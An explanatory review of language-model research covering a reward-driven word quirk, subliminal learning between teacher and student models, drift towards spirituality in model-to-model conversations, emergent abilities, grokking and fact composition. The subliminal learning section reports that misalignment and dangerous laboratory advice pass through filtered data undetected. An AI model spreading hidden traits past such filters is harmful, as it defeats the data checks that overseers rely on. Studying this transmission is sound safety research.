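OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured these words. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, so earlier training must have given the model some tendency to write about goblins. The company says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If a language model scored the answers, its associations between nerdiness and fantasy creatures could have biased the scores, but OpenAI does not say how the scoring worked. Nobody outside the company can check OpenAI's account against the rewards or the training data.

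### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning experiments, researchers know the source of a preference because they gave it to one model, but they disagree about how it passes to another.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a prompt saying that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without the owl prompt, on the remaining sequences and asked it about its favourite animal.

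The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The comparison matters because training on numbers might change a model's answers about animals whatever the teacher preferred.

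Code and written reasoning also transmitted preferences. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues searched the data for signs of the traits by reading examples, asking language models to classify them, and putting them in a model's context. None of these methods reliably detected the traits that students acquired by training on the data.

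More consequential behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an automated research system to fine-tune a teacher model to give dangerous advice about chemistry laboratories, then kept only the answers that another model judged safe. A student trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 18.3 per cent for a student of a normal teacher and 20.3 per cent for the untrained model. However, the answers were about the same subject as the test, so the filter may have missed subtle bad advice, which seems less likely when the training data are lists of numbers.

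It is also unclear what the owl students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a teacher that favours owls could pass on either the preference or just the concept. A student that mentioned owls more often in every context would also name them as its favourite animal, even if it did not prefer them.

### Why the same starting weights help

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, preferences usually failed to transfer when the teacher and student were built from different original models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved copy of a model.

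A theorem in the paper helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that lists how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

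s = ηJᵀJΔ

and the dot product of the two changes is

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖²

This cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened a preference for owls, s will also strengthen that preference or leave it unchanged.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and the teacher's training changed them by (1, 2). On some unrelated input, the output rises with the first weight and falls equally with the second, so J = (1, −1) and the teacher's output is 1 lower than the student's. To match it, the student changes its weights by (−η, η). The first weight moves opposite to the teacher's change, but the second moves with it and counts for more because the teacher's second weight changed more. The dot product of the student's and teacher's changes is therefore −η + 2η = η. If J were (2, −1), the teacher's output would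 not have changed, and the student would learn nothing from it.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. It assumes a single step from the shared starting weights and does not guarantee that later steps will help, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes. It also gives no minimum size for the effect. And it applies directly only when training has changed the teacher's weights. In the main owl experiment, the preference came from a prompt, so the teacher's weights were identical to the student's and Δ was zero.

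Cloud and colleagues tested a case closer to the theorem with a small teacher network that classified handwritten digits. The teacher had extra outputs that were not used in its training. A student with the same starting weights learned to copy only these extra outputs, without being shown any digits, and could then classify digits. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the layers that both sets of outputs share. They predicted that transfer would be weaker with fewer extra outputs, because the student would get less information about those layers, and their experiments confirmed this.

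Shared starting weights are not always enough for a student to acquire its teacher's hidden trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested a tendency to confuse trousers with sandals, using students that copied only the teacher's scores for digits. The student of a small, fully connected network acquired about 41 per cent of the trait, while convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on almost none. Transfer was also weaker when the teacher had moved far from its starting weights, as expected if the theorem holds only near those weights.

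Transfer can also happen without shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it between models that differed in their starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives one condition under which transfer should happen but does not rule out others. Some transfer between different models may also depend on faint clues with an ordinary meaning, especially when the training data are text.

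### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a fragile product of particular training settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences per animal, using LoRA at different ranks. Transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell at higher ranks. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank, and transfer disappeared for every animal when the researchers trained all the weights.

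The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, at the best rank for each combination of prompts. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9 per cent.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
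| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt almost always mentioned wolves under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. To find out why, Nief and colleagues used a variant of their dynamic weight grafting method, switching the LoRA correction on and off at different tokens. Applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the preference for cats or eagles, while applying it everywhere else restored very little. The important changes were in the early MLP layers, which also do most of the enrichment in factual recall.

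These results show where the student stores the preference in this set-up, but the claim that LoRA causes the effect has not held up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the inverted U but noted that every rank had used the same learning rate, although low ranks needed a much higher one. When the researchers tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained.

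With 500,000 different examples, however, students of every rank tested developed a strong preference for cats, and so did the fully trained model. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. High-rank students that saw the same 10,000 examples 40 times preferred cats less than students that saw 25,800 examples twice.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that explains all the teacher's sequences. A model with plenty of freedom and little data can memorise the sequences instead. Lowering the rank, penalising large weight changes or using more varied data makes memorising harder, and all three strengthened transfer. This resembles the argument that emergent misalignment spreads because the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. The researchers chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference among students that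 still wrote coherently, so their figures show how much can transfer rather than how much usually would.

### What the numbers carry

Zur, Loftus and colleagues made the first detailed proposal about the numbers themselves, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Superposition makes the output vectors of different tokens overlap, so raising one token's score also raises the scores of some others. Zur and colleagues call tokens linked this way entangled. In Qwen2.5-7B, "owl" was entangled with "087". A teacher told to love owls should therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" should become slightly more likely to say "owl".

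They found that most animals' entangled numbers were unusually common in those animals' datasets. Without any training, telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1 to 90 per cent. But when they prevented a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from choosing improbable tokens, which should include most entangled ones, the success rate for owls fell only from 60 to about 28 per cent. Entanglement is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

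Schrodi and colleagues proposed that the signal is in divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect. Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer continued when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled, strong evidence that entanglement is not necessary for transfer.

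Neither proposal explains what the student learns from these tokens. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it learns a steering vector. They measured the average change that the teacher's prompt made to the activations and found that fine-tuning moved the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing the prompt's direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of its preference, and adding that learned direction to the original model produced the preference without training.

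The account also predicts that if steering the original model towards an animal does not change its stated favourite, subliminal learning will not work for that animal either. Of 16 animals tested on Qwen, steering failed for four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and subliminal learning failed for all four as well.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals*, steered the teacher with a vector instead of a prompt. The student's activations moved in the vector's direction, most strongly near the layers where the researchers had applied it. They also recovered a similar vector from the numbers alone by searching for the one that best helped the original model predict them.

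Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the same for steered teachers but not for prompted ones. Their Gemma and Llama students acquired a prompted teacher's preference for cats without any change that resembled the cat vector. The choice of vector may explain some of this conflict. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used the model's activations when it was asked to describe cats. But this difference does not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a working steering vector from the prompted teacher's numbers.

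### Which accounts are compatible

Several of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. The work on divergence tokens addresses where the signal is in the data, the steering vector account addresses what the student learns, and Nief and colleagues' experiments address which weights produce it. Early MLP layers could write the vector at "Qwen" because that word appeared in every training example, and later attention heads could carry it to the answer. The Activation Difference Lens detects constant changes like this.

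This combination also helps with the gap in the theorem. Adding a constant vector to the activations is equivalent to changing a constant term in the network, so a prompted teacher behaves somewhat like a model with slightly different weights, even though its weights have not changed. This comparison holds only to the extent that a steering vector approximates the prompt's effect, which Hadley and Gultepe's results call into question.

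Other claims about subliminal learning conflict as stated. One is that it occurs only with LoRA, which is false if it also occurs when all the weights are trained. Another, from Blank and colleagues, is that it needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, but Feng and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent on 100,000 different examples. Both claims seem to describe training on about 10,000 examples.

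Researchers also disagree about whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights shared by the teacher and student, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They argue that noise would have weakened a meaningful link, so the link must be accidental. But noise might also make a model's preferences easier to change with any kind of training, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait often spreads to similar traits in the student. This could happen even if the link is accidental, because arbitrary numbers could still teach a direction close to the directions for related concepts.

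### Conversations that drift towards spirituality

In 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of a Claude 4 model talked to each other with almost no instructions, their conversations tended to end in what it called a "spiritual bliss attractor". This tendency still has no accepted explanation.

Models other than Claude also show this pattern. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models hold long dialogues and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the dialogues into six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and reduction to symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these last two phases within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. One company's training is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and two models from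 the same company can differ.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) links the pattern to self-reference. In its experiments, GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably claimed to have experiences when prompted to keep attending to their own processing. Two copies of a model talking without a topic may end up in a similar situation. The pattern may also build up turn by turn, because chat training rewards warmth and agreement and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. If each turn were 10 per cent more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 turns. In either case, the content could come from stories and spiritual writing in the pretraining data.

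Researchers could test these explanations on an open model with checkpoints saved from each stage of training. If the drift appears only after chat training, they could repeat that stage without rewarding agreement. If it is already in the pretrained model, they could pretrain small models with and without the suspected texts. They could test the role of self-reference by giving both copies a fixed topic unrelated to themselves. Newer models may be less useful for these tests because their training data can include descriptions of the original finding.

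### Why 23 and cats?

The link between 23 and cats in Qwen2.5-7B is a smaller puzzle and easier to settle. Crowding among the output vectors explains why some number would be linked with "cat", but not why that number is 23. The training text may connect the two, as the saying about nine lives connects cats with nine. Or the link may be an accident of the model's random starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe's noise experiment makes this second explanation more plausible, though it didn't test this pair.

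Training several small models on the same text from different random starting weights would distinguish between the two explanations. If most of the models linked cats with the same number, the text would be the likely cause, and researchers could look for the relevant passages by removing parts of the text and training again. If each model linked cats with a different number, there would be no particular passage to find.

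## Capabilities that appear as stored knowledge accumulates

A language model gradually stores more facts as it gets larger or trains for longer, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. If those abilities depend on stored knowledge, it is not obvious why they don't also develop gradually.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

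These thresholds are specific to the models of that time. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them, and they knew of a similar case with instruction fine-tuning. One team had found that it helped only models with around 100 billion weights, but another soon made it work in much smaller ones.

They also suggested that storage could be part of the explanation, since a model may need enough weights to hold a compressed knowledge base before it can answer questions from memory. A storage limit would explain why accuracy rises with model size, as it did gradually in Li's tests on obscure facts, but it would not explain sudden jumps in accuracy.

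### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

For a ten-token answer, a steady improvement in p has this effect:

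| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The last column falls in equal steps, while the middle column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the 0.1 per cent would usually show up as zero, so the ability would look absent. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

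"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models and two arithmetic tasks. Performance improved smoothly with model size when answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of having to be perfect. With the strict scoring but many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. The paper also creates a jump where nobody had reported one, by counting an image network's reconstruction as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

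Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If the probability of the right option rises from 49 to 51 per cent on a two-option question, the score goes from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on a single question. For the score on a whole test to jump, the model has to cross the threshold on many questions at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why it would.

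### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in the probability of the right option and in its squared error, which are both continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. Abrupt changes in continuous measures are less likely to be a scoring artefact, although a change in the words a model uses need not bring a new ability.

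Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that jumps can also come from chance differences between training runs. Developers usually train only one model of each size, but the researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not.

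As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 70 per cent at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a failure followed by a success 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time, and might conclude that the larger size produced the ability. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. So strict scoring didn't create the difference between individual models, though the size at which it appeared depended partly on chance.

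Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output matrix with random weights, and continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some runs still scored near zero and the rest scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, every run scored about 25 per cent or more.

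Most of that jump came from learning to give a valid answer. A model can store many of the facts an exam requires and still score zero until it learns to reply with one of the options. Similarly, a poorly chosen question can fail to retrieve a stored fact. Some jumps on knowledge tests may therefore occur because the model gets better at expressing what it has stored, while the amount it stores grows smoothly.

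### Skills learned in order of frequency

A smooth overall loss is also compatible with sudden gains on particular tasks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Their model makes three assumptions: a network either has a quantum or lacks it, it learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law. The k-th quantum is then useful with probability

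pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. If α is 1, for example, text calls for the tenth quantum a hundredth as often as the first. Suppose every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it is used. After a network has learned the first n, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the sum of the remaining probabilities:

Lₙ − L∞ ∝ Σ pₖ (over all k > n) ∝ n^−α, approximately

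Each new quantum lowers the loss slightly, and thousands of these small drops add up to a smooth curve. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the number of quanta learned, n, is proportional to the number of weights, N, and the loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the loss falls more slowly with the amount of data, D, as D^(−α/(α+1)), because rare quanta need much larger datasets.

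Michaud and colleagues first tested this on data built to satisfy the assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits in a 100-bit string were on. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, and the networks generally learned these first. They learned each puzzle suddenly, and the average loss followed the predicted curve. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that ordinary text has the same structure.

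"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested ordinary text on Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, not counting embeddings. For some tokens the loss fell at a single model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The paper suggests that predicting those tokens depends on several quanta, its term for discrete pieces of knowledge or skill. That may be right, but it is hard to refute with loss curves because it allows both sudden and gradual improvement. The paper acknowledges that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Random differences between runs could also have caused some of the sudden drops, since there was only one model of each size.

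In a more specific test, the researchers looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those whose loss had similar gradients. The tokens in many groups had something recognisable in common, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Based on how loss fell with model size, group sizes should have followed a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite different values.

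The assumption that quanta are independent looks doubtful. The transformer that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies had to develop the right attention patterns before it could learn the facts, so thousands of facts depended on one skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantisation model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which some skills start to develop only when others are complete, and which fits published results on the speed of this fall better.

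The theory also treats a stored fact and an algorithm as the same kind of object. It predicts when a network should acquire either one, given how often text requires it, but doesn't describe what changes inside the network.

### Grokking

Researchers have looked inside the network in one case of sudden learning, called grokking. The network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then starts to get them right. Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022 after seeing it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 = 37 when the modulus is 113.

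There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. A network that trains on some of them can store each answer separately, but those entries are no help with the rest. Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had gone on to answer the unseen sums and found that it was using trigonometry. It represented each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. This places the numbers around a circle. The network then combined the two numbers using the identity

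cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine, and gave each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. The cosine repeats after a full turn, so wrapping around needs no separate step. With w = 2π/113, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to pick out the right answer reliably, so the network added the scores for several values of w.

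The embeddings in this solution are a stored map, like the circle that formed when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network on a ring of 15 nodes. To add, the network must also combine two stored positions using multiplications that did not appear in any training example.

Nanda and colleagues also found that this mechanism began to form well before accuracy on new sums improved, so the sudden improvement followed a gradual change in the weights. For a time, the network contained both the memorised answers and a partly built rule. Varma and colleagues explain why the rule eventually replaces the memorised answers. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the rule covers every example with weights of the same size, so weight decay favours the rule once both fit the data.

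### Full capacity or a race

Morris and colleagues link the start of generalisation to a model's storage capacity. In their experiments with web text, adding data barely improved predictions of new text while the training set was small enough to memorise, and predictions got worse as the set approached the model's capacity. Once the set exceeded that capacity, predictions improved rapidly and the model stored less about individual passages. One theory the researchers mention is that a model without room for every example has to save space by storing what the examples share.

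They describe this as the beginning of grokking, but they compare models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking happens to one network as it trains on one dataset. A network that groks has already memorised its whole training set, so it cannot have run out of capacity.

Song and Ye tested the role of capacity directly, mainly on modular division. With a modulus of 113, half of the table contains 6,328 examples. Memorising their answers as if they were random would take about 43,300 bits, or about 55,000 weights at 0.785 bits per weight. Many networks larger than this generalised immediately, without memorising first, which is evidence against the idea that full capacity is what forces a network to find the rule. Some networks slightly too small to memorise the answers also learned the task, which suggests that the rule takes up less space than the table.

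They propose instead that grokking depends on whether a network learns the rule or memorises the data first. They measured how many passes through the data each network needed to answer unseen problems, and how many the same network needed to memorise an equal amount of random information. Both numbers fell as networks grew, but the number for memorisation fell more. Small networks learn the rule first and show no delay, while larger ones memorise first and then grok.

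Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two times became equal closely tracked the smallest size at which all ten training runs showed a delay (rank correlation 0.988). But the predicted size was consistently too high, and grokking typically started at a size about 32 per cent smaller. Extrapolating the fitted curves suggested that no network would grok reliably for prime moduli above about 168, because memorising the larger table would take too long. Song and Ye found five exceptions just above that value, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

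Both sets of results may hold for their own data. Arithmetic has a compact rule that a small network can find quickly, while most content in web text has no such rule. The race between memorising and learning the rule is also hard to measure, because a network may be memorising during the time counted as learning the rule. Song and Ye have not yet applied their method to natural language.

### Combining facts from separate documents

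As a model stores more facts, its accuracy can rise faster on questions that need several facts than on questions that need only one. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of having stored each of two facts, and the chances are independent, it has a 9 per cent chance of having stored both. If the chance for each fact rises to 90 per cent, the chance for both rises to 81 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-token answer. The faster gain needs no new mechanism, provided that the model can connect the facts once it has stored them.

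That condition often fails when the model cannot write out its reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku could get from Dallas to Texas to Austin internally, but it had probably seen those common facts together many times. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, revised 2025) fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts that appeared in separate documents. The models could state each fact and could combine them when allowed to reason in writing, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance. They did succeed when one fact was invented and the other was a real one from pretraining, so the failure is not a general inability to take two steps.

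A likely reason is the order of the layers. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, so it has to find the first answer early enough for a later layer to look up the second. If the second fact is stored only in the early layers, the model can't use it by then, even though it is in the weights. Writing the first answer down solves the problem, because the model then starts again from the bottom layer. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Yue and colleagues, supports this explanation. Their small transformers learned to combine two facts after training far beyond memorisation, but only when those facts had appeared in two-step training questions. Facts that had appeared only on their own were apparently missing from the upper layers.

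Models can sometimes combine information from many documents during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on statements of the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". No document named the city. Afterwards, the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about it, without any distances in the prompt or written reasoning. The effect was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

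One distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, and two circles usually cross at two points, so the model must have used several documents. It could have done this without reasoning from one document to the next, because the training updates add up. Each update changes how the model represents the city's code name, in whatever direction makes the distance in that document more probable. If the model can already estimate distances between cities it knows, a representation close to its representation of Paris will fit all the documents.

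Research from 2025 by Wang, Engels and colleagues makes this simple account more plausible. They found that in many such cases, LoRA fine-tuning had effectively added one constant vector to the activations, which steered the model towards the right concept. The same thing seems to happen in some subliminal learning. An apparent deduction from scattered evidence can therefore be the ordinary accumulation of a trace, although it depends on the model's existing knowledge of geography.

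### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to distinguish stored answers from reusable methods in the pretraining data. Documents containing the answer were often among the most influential for factual questions, but almost never for simple mathematical problems. The influential documents for those problems often showed how to carry out the procedure, sometimes in code. A document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line.

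This is good evidence that the models were not just reciting solutions, although influence scores can be unreliable. Even when the scores identify useful documents, they don't show what the network learned to do with them.

Studies of networks' internals suggest that facts and procedures are hard to separate completely. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that approximated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. The second path used features that act like entries in a memorised addition table, in this case that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model was using a table of small sums within a method that works for larger ones. This may be why arithmetic suffered so badly when Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model most involved in memorisation.

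*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a paper by Lu and colleagues, which concludes that supposedly emergent abilities result from "in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge". Memory is only one of these three factors. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, and a model needs a mechanism for that no matter how many facts it has stored.

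Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers. One-layer models learned to perfectly add numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but they failed on longer numbers, and widening the layer to give them more room for storage did not help. With the width fixed at eight attention heads, highly successful runs suddenly appeared when the models reached three layers.
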